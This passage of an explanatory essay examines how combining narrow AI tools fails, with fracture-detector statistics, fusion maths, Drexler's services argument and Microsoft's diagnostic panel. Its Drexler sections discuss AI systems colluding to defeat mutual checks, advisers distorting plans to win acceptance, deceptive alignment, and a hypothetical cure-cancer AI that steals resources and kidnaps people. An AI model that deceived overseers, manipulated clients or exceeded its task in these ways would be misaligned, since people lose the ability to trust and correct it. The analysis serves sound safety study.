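# Combining Many Narrow AI Tools into One Decision Picture: How It Fails, and Whether It Is Safer Than a Single Agent

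## What it means to combine narrow AI tools into one decision picture

Hospitals, armed forces and other institutions use AI systems that each do one thing. A hospital may run one program that detects fractures in X-rays, another that predicts sepsis and another that forecasts how many beds will be free that night. An army may run one program that spots vehicles in aerial images and another that transcribes radio traffic. The people making decisions don't have time to check each program in turn, so institutions combine the outputs into a decision picture, a single display, score or recommendation that a person or machine acts on. In a hospital, this may be a ranked list of patients. Armed forces use a common operational picture, which is one display shared by several commands. The US military's Maven Smart System builds such a display partly from the outputs of AI tools.

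### Tools, agents and orchestrators

A narrow tool is an AI system built or used for one bounded task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research by an international group of experts, similarly defines narrow AI as a system for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking web search results. A general-purpose model can also serve as a narrow tool, as when a hospital uses a language model only to summarise discharge letters. A unified agent, by contrast, is one AI system that chooses its own sequence of actions across many domains to pursue a goal.

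Narrow versus general and tool versus agent are separate distinctions that are easy to confuse. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agents by generality, and its lowest grade describes an agent that can master a single game but cannot transfer the skill even to closely related tasks. So an agent can be narrow. Writers also use the word "agent" for programs that would count as tools on the definition above. In *Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care* (Journal of Medical Internet Research, 2026), Athni imagines a trauma centre's emergency department with three programs, all called agents. Agent A screens X-rays for long-bone fractures and classifies them by type. Its output goes at the same time to Agent B, which decides which patients get rooms first, and to Agent C, which helps with triage (deciding who needs care soonest) and with allocating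 the department's resources. Each has one assigned job, so each is a narrow tool. This example is small enough to use throughout what follows.

Combining tools requires an orchestrator, a component that decides which tool runs when and puts the results together. It can be a plain script. *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes workflows, in which programmers fix the path through the tools beforehand, from agents, in which a language model directs the process as it goes. In one design it describes, a central model breaks a task into parts, delegates them to other models and combines their results. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, points out that in such a design nobody declares in advance which subtasks depend on which, and the orchestrator works out the order during the task.

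In Athni's department, a script would send every fracture label to the same two tools. A language model in the same position might skip the classifier for one patient and run it twice for another. That flexibility is useful when nobody can predict the steps a task will need. However, the hospital can no longer diagram how the tools will connect before the patient arrives, and the orchestrator itself begins to look like an agent.

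### Measuring one tool

A false positive is an alarm where there is no fracture, and a false negative is a fracture that the tool misses. Sensitivity is the share of real fractures that the tool flags, calculated as true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. Specificity is the share of fracture-free cases that the tool does not flag, calculated as true negatives divided by the sum of true negatives and false positives.

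In *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms for musculoskeletal trauma detection* (2025), Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues ran two commercial fracture detectors, BoneView and RBfracture, on 998 emergency X-rays. Two specialists had agreed that 413 of the images showed a fracture or dislocation and that the other 585 did not. BoneView flagged 369 of the 413 (89.3% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 67 of the 585 (88.5% specificity).

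Sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other, and whoever sets the confidence cut-off sets the balance. Altmann-Schneider, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection*, tested three detectors on 3,414 X-rays of children. They counted the doubtful results first as fractures and then as clear. On elbow X-rays, this change alone lowered RBfracture's sensitivity from 87.5% to 72.8% and raised its specificity from 86.8% to 98.7%.

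A tool is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the event happens, so about 70% of the cases it scores at 70% should turn out positive. BoneView marks a fracture as doubtful when its confidence is between 50% and 90%. Altmann-Schneider and colleagues found that 40 of 66 doubtful results on lower legs were real fractures, or 61%, compared with 44 of 157 on elbows, or 28%. Someone who read the scores as probabilities would be roughly right about lower legs but would greatly overestimate the chance of a fracture in elbows. A doctor who sees many elbows may learn to discount the score, but a program that takes it as input will not unless someone builds in a correction.

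### A chain

In a chain, the output of one tool is the input of the next. A tool is upstream of those that use its output, and they are downstream of it. Athni's department has a short chain that forks, with the classifier's label going to both the room tool and the triage tool. Suppose, as Athni does, that the classifier labels a complex fracture as simple. Both tools then use the label as if it were accurate, and the patient may end up too low on both lists. A nurse who compares the lists will see that they agree, but both depend on the same misread image.

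The name for this failure is error propagation. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, study it in the perception software of driverless cars. They separate a primary error, which a module makes although its input was good, from a propagated error, which bad input from upstream sets off. Fog spoils a camera image, the detection module then misses a car in it, and the module after that gets the car's position wrong. For a module with one other module upstream of it, they model the rate of errors at time *t* as

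$$\lambda(t) = \lambda^0 + \sum_{t_j < t} \alpha \, e^{-\beta (t - t_j)}$$

Here λ⁰ is the constant rate at which the module errs by itself, and the *t<sub>j</sub>* are the times of earlier errors upstream. α measures how much an upstream error immediately raises the rate, and β how quickly that effect fades. An upstream error makes a downstream one more likely but not certain. A downstream error doesn't show where it began, so Pan and colleagues had to inject errors into a driving simulator and infer statistically which later errors came from them.

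The fading term suits a car, where a new camera image soon overrides the last one, but it suits an emergency department much less well. A patient may have only one set of X-rays, and a wrong label stands until somebody looks again, so β is close to zero.

Real chains are also longer than Athni's. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, divides a radiology department's work into nine stages and describes how one stage can affect later ones even when no tool passes data to another. If a scheduling tool fails to predict missed appointments, the time for each scan may shrink. Hurried scans blur more often, so the software that cleans up images has worse images to work with. Athni proposes that the on-call radiologist review the classifier's output before anyone relies on it for key decisions. A check at the start of the chain protects every later step, but it takes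 up the radiologist's time, which is part of what the hospital hoped to save.

### A merger

Suppose the hospital buys a second fracture detector and runs both on every image. In a merger, several tools process the same case and a rule turns their outputs into one answer. Engineers use the term data fusion for the wider practice of combining information from several sources into one estimate. The rule for a merger may be a vote, an average, or "raise the alarm if either tool does". Pan and colleagues describe parallel modules in a car as redundancy because when one fails, the others can compensate.

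How far they can depends on whether the tools fail on the same cases. Huhtanen and colleagues worked out the rates for the either-tool rule, and the counts in the third row below follow from those rates. The fourth row, for a stricter rule, follows by arithmetic from the other three.

| Rule | Injuries missed (of 413) | False alarms (of 585) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoneView alone | 44 | 67 | 89.3% | 88.5% |
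| RBfracture alone | 53 | 63 | 87.2% | 89.2% |
| Alarm if either flags | 33 | 97 | 92.0% | 83.4% |
| Alarm only if both flag | 64 | 33 | 84.5% | 94.4% |

Adding RBfracture to BoneView under the either-tool rule caught only 11 of the 44 injuries that BoneView had missed and produced 30 more false alarms. If the two detectors failed independently, the chance that both would miss a given injury would be 44/413 × 53/413, or about 1.4%, so they would have missed about 6 injuries together, but they missed 33. Errors that occur together more often than independent failures would are called correlated errors, and they are the characteristic weakness of a merger.

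Some injuries are hard for any detector, which partly explains the shared misses. BoneView missed 28% of the injuries that the specialists rated subtle and RBfracture missed 36%, while each missed only 5% of the obvious ones. But if the detectors had failed independently within each group, they would have shared only about 11 misses, a third of the actual number.

Agreement between the tools is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The two detectors gave the same answer on roughly 903 of the 998 images, and roughly 66 of those shared answers were wrong. Tools have a shared blind spot when most or all of them get a whole kind of case wrong. The three detectors tested on the children's X-rays probably have one, since they all did poorly on medial epicondyle avulsions, injuries in which a piece of bone tears away on the inner side of the elbow.

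### A shared record

Tools can also work together indirectly, by reading from and writing to one shared database, which in a hospital is usually the electronic health record. Athni's classifier would write "simple fracture" into the patient's file, and the room tool and the triage tool would read that entry the next time they ran. This is practical because tools from different vendors need only work with the database, and a correction made there can reach them all.

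However, the correction reaches the tools only when they next read the file. If a radiologist changes the label to "complex" at 10:20 and the room tool last read the file at 10:05, the decision picture may show the corrected diagnosis beside a priority computed from the old one until the tool reads the file again. If the radiologist instead types the correction into a free-text note that the triage tool does not process, that tool misses the correction even though it is in the file.

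Other entries are wrong from the start. *The Real "Catch" in Clinical Automation*, an editorial, objects that many AI tools treat the health record as infallible, so a careless choice from a drop-down menu or an old copied-and-pasted note enters the model as fact. The record then works like an upstream tool whose accuracy nobody has measured. Because every tool reads the same entry, one error can make tools agree even if they share no code or training data.

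### A loop

A tool's outputs change what people do, and the results become data on which tools later run and retrain. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses two constructed cases to show that this loop can either confirm a model's predictions or make them look wrong. In one, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients go without it and die, and after retraining the model puts their chance at zero. In the other case, a model warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall, and doctors prevent the fall by giving fluids and a steroid in time. The warning then counts as a false alarm. A test of calibration,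 which compares predicted probabilities with what happened, would therefore overrate the harmful model and underrate the useful one.

The fracture classifier could get into the first kind of loop. If patients with a "simple" label wait longest and nobody X-rays them again, some complex fractures will stay mislabeled as simple in the archive, and the next version of the classifier will be trained on them.

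When several tools share a feedback loop, they can interfere with one another. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation, based on data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions, of one model that predicted death and another that predicted acute kidney injury. Retraining the death model once after a period of use reduced its specificity by 9% to 39%. A new death model that the researchers built after the kidney model had been in use lost 8% to 15%. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, an account from one of the institutions behind the study, explains that when doctors act on one prediction, they also prevent deaths that would have followed from that complication. The patterns that the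 other model learned then no longer hold, and its predictions go out of date unless somebody gathers fresh data.

Because the study was a simulation, the size of the effect on a real ward is uncertain. It would also be hard to measure there. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* notes that other AI tools in use at the same time can change which patients receive treatment, which makes a decline in any one tool harder to detect. Unlike error propagation, interference can begin without either tool making a mistake, because the success of one tool can damage the performance of the other.

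### Where opinions divide

In his services model, Eric Drexler argues that many task-bound AI services can supply general capability without the dangers of a single goal-directed agent. People who work on data fusion say that combining sources reduces error. Others, many of whom study accidents in complex systems, say that combined systems fail in ways their parts do not. These positions differ on five questions: whether a collection of tools comes to behave like an agent, whether the tools share the same blind spots, whether tools that pass their own tests work together, whether people catch errors in the combined picture, and who is accountable for the decision.

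## The case for many bounded services instead of one general agent

Early writing on the dangers of advanced AI was mostly about a single machine. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that such a machine may be an agent with a goal, and that if people have specified the goal badly, they may no longer be able to stop it.

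In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a reply to Bostrom, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) accepts that AI could come to speed up its own development with no obvious limit, but denies that this requires an agent. He argues that a large collection of services, each with a limited task, could do everything people hope to get from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual work. He offers this both as a description of where AI was already heading and as advice to developers to stay on that path. He reasons from engineering practice and ran no experiments to test his argument.

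### From research to general ability

Drexler starts from how people make AI. AI advances through research and development, which consists of many separate jobs, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks, designing chips, talking to customers, building prototypes and watching for faults after release. The people doing these jobs use one another's results, but nobody has to be good at everything.

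If AI will eventually be able to do any task that people do, it will eventually be able to do the tasks that make up AI research, and developers can hand those over one at a time. By 2017 programs were already searching for better network designs and training procedures, although people still had to define what the programs searched through. Each tool that works makes the next round of research faster. This is Good's feedback loop, but no machine in it rewrites itself. One program proposes a design, another trains a model with that design, and another tests the result. Combining these programs into one machine would add work, because the parts would then have to fit tightly together and run without outside help.

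Drexler defines general intelligence as the ability to develop new capabilities, and points out that a collection of services has this ability if one of them builds new services. He compares the range of possible tasks to a floor and each service to a tile, with larger tiles for broader services and gaps for tasks that no existing service can do. When a request falls in a gap, the service-building service makes a tool for it, which takes time, data and computing power the first time and much less afterwards. If the collection can fill any gap this way, it can do whatever an AGI could do, even though no single service can do every task.

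Agents appear only at the end, as one of the things such a collection could build. Drexler thinks there would be little practical reason to build the risky kind, which changes itself and pursues open-ended goals. Buyers care about what an AI system does for them, such as driving a car or caring for a patient, and if services can do all of it, a single system with its own goals adds nothing they need. Drexler doesn't rely heavily on this claim about incentives. He predicts in the same report that somebody will probably build AGI unless others prevent it, simply because so many people want to.

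### Where the goals go

Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He also argued that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as survival and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly any goal. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave Drexler an example in a conversation around 1990. A machine whose only aim is to play the best possible game of chess could still have reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery.

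Drexler accepts both of Bostrom's claims and uses the first to limit the second. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, then a highly intelligent system can have a task that ends in a second. Staying in existence helps only if the goal concerns the future. A translation program that has finished a sentence has nothing left to achieve, so it would gain nothing from protecting itself or collecting more computers, however well it translates. Drexler thinks nearly all practical work divides into bounded tasks like this, including the work of running the collection, such as asking users what they want, assigning computers and checking quality.

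The collection as a whole may still drift towards the familiar subgoals of survival and gaining resources, because useful software tends to stay in use and firms that sell it tend to gain resources. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light, and says that they don't amount to a will, just as an economy's tendencies don't. Critics doubt that tropisms differ so clearly from a will, which is the first of the five questions taken up later.

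### Why bounded services might be safer

Drexler argues that, contrary to a common assumption, optimising a system harder for a bounded task makes it less dangerous, provided that the developers also penalise side effects and the use of computing power. For example, a developer who pushes a translation program to be accurate while using little computing power will remove whatever does not help it translate, including any capacity to make elaborate plans.

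The second safeguard is to separate training from use. A company can train a program, freeze it, test the frozen version and release that, although we tend to expect machines to keep learning on the job as people do. Self-driving cars show why this also makes commercial sense. If *N* cars send their experience to one development centre, the fleet gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time a single car would need. If the developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, only about one car in *N* has to make that error. If each car instead kept learning on its own, nobody could test in advance how it would come to behave.

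Dividing a system into separate parts also gives people places to inspect it and intervene. Drexler relies on controlling what goes into and out of a neural network, without expecting anyone to understand its inside, since a component can't pass on information it never received. People could also watch which services a system calls on. A program that organises food production will use services for cooking and delivery, but a call to one for making nerve poisons should set off an alarm, whether or not anyone can read the program's internal workings. Developers can also test a vision component separately, reuse it elsewhere and replace it if it fails.

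#### Services that check each other

Drexler argues that very capable question-answering systems can be used to check one another even if they might give deceptive answers for purposes of their own. The standard worry is that such systems would collude, which would make the checks useless. He replies that collusion needs special conditions. It is easiest when the parties are few and similar, deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can succeed despite a few defections. Designers can create the opposite conditions by asking several different systems for proposals and having many critics review each proposal, so that a single honest critic is enough to expose a deception. They can also use frozen copies that keep no memory of earlier cases, and give each copy only the information its task requires.

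Suppose that each of five critics lets a bad proposal through one time in five, and that they do so independently. All five will then let it through with probability

$$0.2^5 = 0.00032,$$

or about once in 3,000 bad proposals. Adding more untrustworthy critics makes the system more trustworthy, which is the surprising part of Drexler's argument.

The calculation depends entirely on the systems being independent. The two fracture detectors in the previous section could not collude, yet they shared far more misses than independent detectors would have. Drexler's measures target deliberate cooperation, and some of them, such as wiping memory, do not prevent unintentional errors that several systems share. Diversity would help with both problems, but only if the critics make different errors, which different names or makers do not guarantee. A later section reports measurements of how much today's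 models differ.

Drexler also answers a more extreme worry, that superintelligent systems would work out that others like themselves exist and would collude without communicating. He says such systems would also work out that the collection includes adversaries unlike themselves, and that collusion was likely to fail. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how minds nobody has observed would reason.

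#### People choosing among plans

The last safeguard is that people make the important choices. Drexler expects people to hand over many tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or trading shares within milliseconds, because the slower side loses. He sees much less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, because a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a list of excellent options, and a person can choose from it even when time is short.

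A clever adviser might still steer the person who chooses. Drexler's answer turns on what developers train the adviser to do. Let *V(a)* be the value of a plan *a* if the client carries it out and *p(a)* the chance that the client will, and count a rejected plan as worth nothing. An adviser trained to produce results maximises

$$p(a)\,V(a),$$

while an adviser trained to produce good results *given that the client accepts* maximises *V(a)* alone. Take a plan worth 10 that has an even chance of acceptance when the adviser describes it honestly. Under the first objective it scores 5. If the adviser plays down the cost and raises the chance of acceptance to 90%, the score rises to 9. Under the second objective the plan scores 10 however the adviser describes it, so the distortion gains nothing.

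This works in theory, but the second objective is hard to train for. Developers see results only for plans that someone carried out, and the easiest thing to measure is whether clients liked the advice. Drexler himself expects that where developers compete for customers, the systems with the most appealing advice may win, just as false news stories often win attention.

### An example: building a hospital

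Drexler's detailed example is engineering design in general, which is easy to apply to a particular building. Suppose a city wants a new hospital. Drexler's later essay *The Platform* divides the work of making something into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation, and design is the most interesting of these stages.

To design a hospital, one service interviews nurses, surgeons and patients and writes down in ordinary language what they want. Another turns this into specifications, such as the number of operating theatres and the longest acceptable distance from the ambulance bay to the resuscitation room. Once the city's health board has approved these, several competing services propose layouts, drawing on a library of earlier hospitals. Simulators run imaginary patients through each layout and estimate costs, and critics look for faults, including one that looks only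 for ways infections could spread. Bad layouts drop out, the services revise the rest, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the board receives perhaps four designs, each with its costs, benefits and risks. One may be cheap to build and another cheap to run, and no formula settles which matters more, so the board chooses.

The later stages divide the work in much the same way.

| Stage | What the services do | What people decide |
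|---|---|---|
| Development | Simulate a trial ward, find faults, revise the drawings | Whether staff can work in the ward, and whether the plans meet the building code |
| Production | Order materials, schedule the trades, compare the work with the drawings | Which contracts to sign, and whether to exceed the budget |
| Deployment | Plan the move, draft staff rosters, run tools such as a fracture classifier | When to open, and how to treat each patient |
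| Adaptation | Compare waiting times with the forecasts, suggest changes | Which changes to make |

No service in this arrangement has the task of making the city healthy. Frightening scenarios about AI start with broad goals like that one. Drexler quotes a paper on AI safety in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps people for experiments, since nothing in its goal rules this out. He replies that nobody would organise cancer research as one task. Laboratories, reviewers, funders, regulators and doctors each do a part of it, and the law requires human oversight of experiments on patients. AI could take over much of the work in each part while the parts stay separate.

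This arrangement doesn't protect against error propagation, which can happen even when no service has a bad goal. In the example, if the first service underestimates how many elderly patients the hospital will have, all four designs will have too few beds for them. Competition among the designers won't reveal the error because they all worked from the same specifications. The board might notice, but only if a member knows the city well enough to question a number that all four designs share.

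### What language models changed

A month after Drexler's report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early language model. Drexler had imagined specialised programs for specialised services, but developers instead built a single kind of program that could translate, write code, summarise documents and answer medical questions.

By 2023 he had reviewed the report almost section by section. He judged that its general picture had held up well but its details much less so. Companies were selling language models as services and adapting them to particular jobs through extra training or written instructions. He drew a new lesson from this, that general ability makes it easier to fill narrow roles. He also thought that language models strengthened his distinction between learning and acting, because they learn a great deal about the world from text without acting in it.

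Other parts of the case had weakened. Drexler had argued that building one general agent would be harder than building separate services, but he now granted that language models undercut this argument significantly, though not decisively. General agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and he thought people would probably build them. A language model can also behave as if it had goals without having any of its own. Given the wrong instructions, it can play the part of an AI that plans to conquer the world, and if it does this well enough, it may do as much damage as an AI that really had that goal.

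The largest change, to my reading of the argument's logic, would be easy to miss: the limits have moved.

In 2019 the limits on what a tool could do were built into the tool. A fracture classifier, for example, has no ability to prescribe drugs. A language model that summarises discharge letters may well be able to draft a prescription, but its instructions and the hospital's decision not to connect it to the pharmacy keep it to its job. Drexler's comparison of a racing car and a bus no longer fits this case, since the cheapest way to get a good summariser is often to take a general model and give it a narrow role. The safety of the arrangement then depends much more on who controls permissions and connections.

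### Open agencies

Drexler's later writing emphasises the organisation around the models. *The Open Agency Model* proposes "open agencies" in place of opaque, unitary agents for important work that combines human guidance with AI planning. An open agency resembles a government agency or a firm, with separate roles and written plans. A unitary agent may keep its plan inside a neural network, whereas an open agency requires one component to write the plan down so that others can criticise it and carry it out. A badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

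Drexler's most recent overview, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, draws together twenty-seven essays and dates from around the end of 2025. It compares an open agency to the organisations that sent spacecraft to the Moon, in which no single person understood everything. Competing models generate plans, and people choose among them with help from other AI systems that point out problems and trade-offs. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets and limited authority, while monitors report what happens so that people can revise the plan. He thinks this structure still works if every role goes to a superintelligent system. It also changes the problem of corrigibility, the difficulty of correcting an AI that has reason to resist correction. If the plan already includes steps for revising it, a revision doesn't interfere with anything the components are trying to finish.

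Drexler also says in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that events have supported his view. He argues that systems with many components have become dominant, and that "agentic" products are workflows that organise task-focused behaviour without autonomously pursuing goals. The first claim is easier to accept than the second. His description of agentic products fits what Anthropic's developer guide calls workflows, but in what the guide calls agents, a model decides which tasks come next and partly sets the boundaries between them.

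### The risks Drexler concedes

One chapter of Drexler's 2019 report lists ways that AI services could do damage. A collection of services that can build anything can build a dangerous agent, so general services would make the agents he wants to avoid easier to create. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. People might also deliberately create adaptive systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, which he calls a particularly difficult problem.

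People can misuse AI services even without a general agent. Services that help a chemist or a security team can also help someone who wants to hurt people, and Drexler expects advanced AI to empower such people in ways nobody has yet imagined. By 2023 he expected the dominant threat to be misaligned humans, whether careless, power-hungry or malicious.

Some services harm the people who enjoy them. Drexler points to games that AI makes more addictive and to XiaoIce, a chatbot trained to form supportive emotional relationships while keeping conversations going as long as possible, which it did very well. Developers can bound, test and freeze such a service before release and still harm its users through what they chose to optimise. Bounding a service limits what it does outside its task, but doesn't prevent harm from the task itself.

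Finally, services may combine in ways that nobody planned. Drexler expects perverse interactions among services to be routine, and he asks for more research on how linked services might come to behave like an agent. He thinks developers will meet small failures long before large ones and will learn from them. This is reasonable when failures are visible, such as a program crashing. In a hospital, a poor combination of tools may only make some patients wait slightly longer, and nobody may trace the delay to the tools. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he adds several risks from research on language models, including deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while holding different aims. He considers all of these engineering and governance problems, and denies that they follow from high capability in itself.

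### Reception and premises

In the newsletter *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. In the guide *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an admirer who has followed Drexler for more than a decade calls a deep rejection of anthropomorphism a cornerstone of his thinking, and admits that he can be frustrating to read.

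Other AI safety researchers have been less persuaded, mainly because they doubt that hard work divides into bounded tasks. They argue that either the services all lack whatever makes general intelligence powerful and so can't do the most important jobs, or one of them has it and the whole problem of controlling an AGI reappears inside that service. In an open agency, that service would most likely be the planner. A system that can invent a workable plan for something very difficult must model the world, foresee obstacles and think about how people will react, and these are the abilities that made the single agent frightening.

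Drexler replies that a planner only proposes. Its plan goes to critics and then to people, and isn't carried out until they approve it. Safety then depends on the critics, who have to understand a plan well enough to find a flaw that the planner may have hidden. That seems achievable for a hospital design, since engineers know what a bad floor plan looks like and can check most of it by simulation. But if a plan draws on science nobody has yet mastered, people would have to rely on some AI systems to check others, and the argument would depend almost entirely on the critics being different enough from the planner and from one another.

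The argument also depends on people having the time, knowledge and authority to refuse a tool's recommendation. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority because giving it up would bring them growing risk for little benefit. He may well be right about generals and ministers, but many decisions that AI tools inform fall to people such as tired doctors and junior officers, who face a long queue of recommendations and have little to gain from questioning any one of them.

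Some people might ignore the advice and build an open-ended agent. Drexler thinks a well-prepared world could contain such an agent, because defenders would already have superintelligent services for security and far more resources than any newcomer. That depends on the services arriving first and on somebody using them for defence in time. In 2023 he admitted that general agents may be easier to develop than he had thought. If so, defenders would have a shorter head start.

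## The case that combining sources reduces error

People who work on data fusion make a much older and more modest claim than Drexler's, which is that an estimate from several imperfect sources is usually better than an estimate from just one of them. A ship's navigator takes bearings on several landmarks for this reason. A short calculation shows how large the gain can be and what conditions it requires.

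### Three calculations

#### Voting

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority does better than a single voter. Suppose that three fracture detectors are each right 80% of the time and the hospital goes with the majority. The majority is right if all three detectors are right or if exactly two are, which happens with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.$$

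The error rate falls from 20% to 10.4%, although none of the detectors has improved. With five detectors the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time, and this error rate approaches zero as the number of detectors grows.

The chance that all three detectors are right is 0.8³ only if their results are independent, meaning that one detector's success on an image doesn't change the probability that the others succeed. Each detector must also be right more than half the time, because otherwise adding voters makes the majority less accurate. A simple vote works best when the detectors are equally accurate. If one is right 95% of the time and the other two 70%, the majority is right only 88.9% of the time, and the hospital would do better to use the best detector alone.

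#### Combining evidence by odds

Suppose that army analysts see a truck under some trees and think there is a 10% chance that it carries a missile launcher. The odds are then 1 to 9. A program that reads aerial images flags the truck as a launcher. The strength of this report is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the report is if the launcher is there than if it isn't. A program that flags 80% of launchers and 8% of ordinary trucks has a likelihood ratio of 10. To update the odds, the analysts multiply them by this ratio, which gives 10 to 9, or a 53% chance. If an intercepted radio signal and a radar return each have the same ratio, the odds become

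$$\frac{1}{9} \times 10 \times 10 \times 10 = \frac{1000}{9} \approx 111,$$

or about 99%. Any one of the reports would have left the analysts close to a coin flip.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the reports are independent among cases where the truth is the same. For example, ordinary trucks that the image program misidentifies must be no more likely than other ordinary trucks to be misidentified by the radar. The two fracture detectors that Huhtanen and colleagues tested were far from independent. Each had a ratio of about 8, so an alarm from both should have had a ratio of about 63, but it was only 15 on the 998 X-rays.

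Advocates of fusion have a good answer here in combining different kinds of sensors. Clouds block a camera's view but not a radio receiver's signal, and a wooden decoy may look like a launcher without transmitting like one. Two programs that read the same X-ray lack this advantage because they both depend on the same image.

#### Averaging

Two sensors each estimate a vehicle's position with a typical error σ of 10 metres, where σ is the standard deviation. If the analysts average the two estimates, the typical error is

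$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2}{4}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71\,\sigma,$$

or about 7 metres. The error shrinks by a factor of about 1.4 because the two sensors sometimes err in opposite directions and partly cancel out. It takes four sensors to halve it. The formula assumes independence by leaving out any term for errors that go together. If both sensors rely on the same faulty map, both are wrong by the same distance in the same direction, and the average is wrong by that distance too.

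Engineers rarely take a plain average, because sources differ in quality. If one sensor has a typical error of 10 metres and another has 20, the plain average is off by about 11 metres, which is worse than the good sensor alone. But if engineers weight each sensor by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error, the good one counts four times as much and the combined error falls to 8.9 metres. So even a poor source helps, provided that someone has measured its error. This is a strong argument for combining the sources an institution already has, including an old radar or a mediocre classifier.

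### Microsoft's diagnostic panel

The best-known medical test of a combined system comes from Microsoft. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, an orchestrator in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that would best distinguish them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for inconsistencies. After debating, the panel asks the patient a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

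To test it, the researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The person or AI system taking the exercise starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A separate language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the file has no result for a test, that model makes up a plausible one. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one, and the software adds up what the tests would have cost. The AI systems in the table all ran on OpenAI's o3 model.

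| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (56 of the cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

To judge whether combining helps, the panel should be compared with o3 alone. Without a budget, the panel was right 3.3 percentage points more often, a difference small enough to be chance, but it also cut the cost by 40%, which was too large a reduction to be chance. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked early whether the patient had swallowed any sanitizer and reached the right diagnosis for $795. The panel improved accuracy more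 with other models, by 11 percentage points on average, with the largest gains for models that were weak to begin with.

The last row of the table comes closest to Condorcet's jury, because several panels worked on the case separately and another panel chose among their diagnoses. The gain over o3 alone was statistically significant but smaller than independence would allow. Three independent panels that were each right 81.9% of the time would produce a correct majority in about 91% of cases. These panels all ran on the same model, so they were very unlikely to be independent.

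#### The comparison with physicians

The physicians' score got most of the attention. Microsoft announced that its system was more than four times as accurate as experienced doctors. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the doctors had worked without textbooks or colleagues, that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions about human ability, and that the journal had picked the cases for being atypical. Nori and colleagues restricted the doctors' resources because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answers. They concede that generalists would normally refer such patients to specialists.

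None of the 304 patients was healthy, so the researchers could not measure false alarms, a limitation that affects any use of the system. A system that suspected a rare disease in every patient would do fairly well on these cases but would order many needless biopsies in an ordinary clinic.

*Science* published a newer version of the study in October 2026 that answers part of the criticism. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians got 22% of the complex cases right without textbooks and online references and 36% with them, while the system got 83%. The restriction mattered, as the critics had said, but lifting it closed less than a quarter of the gap. On a new set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The study did not include teams of specialists, who would usually handle the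 hardest cases, and did not measure patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston in which patients will talk to the system while doctors assess them separately.

These figures don't show how much of the success comes from the panel and how much from the underlying model. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that performance depends heavily on the model and that the orchestrator's gains are limited in emergencies. *GraphDx* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports the same dependence. It found that Microsoft's panel improved accuracy on the large model DeepSeek-V3, where it scored 8.05, but scored only 5.38 on the smaller Llama-3.3. That fits poorly with the claim that weak models gain the most. On records from real hospital patients, the panel's scores were lower and varied widely, and its tests cost $1,497, compared with $340 for the rival system. According to *GraphDx*, the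 likely reason is that messy clinical notes confused the debate. The rival system also combines several agents, so these results are evidence against one way of combining them more than against combining in general.

### Other clinical results from 2026

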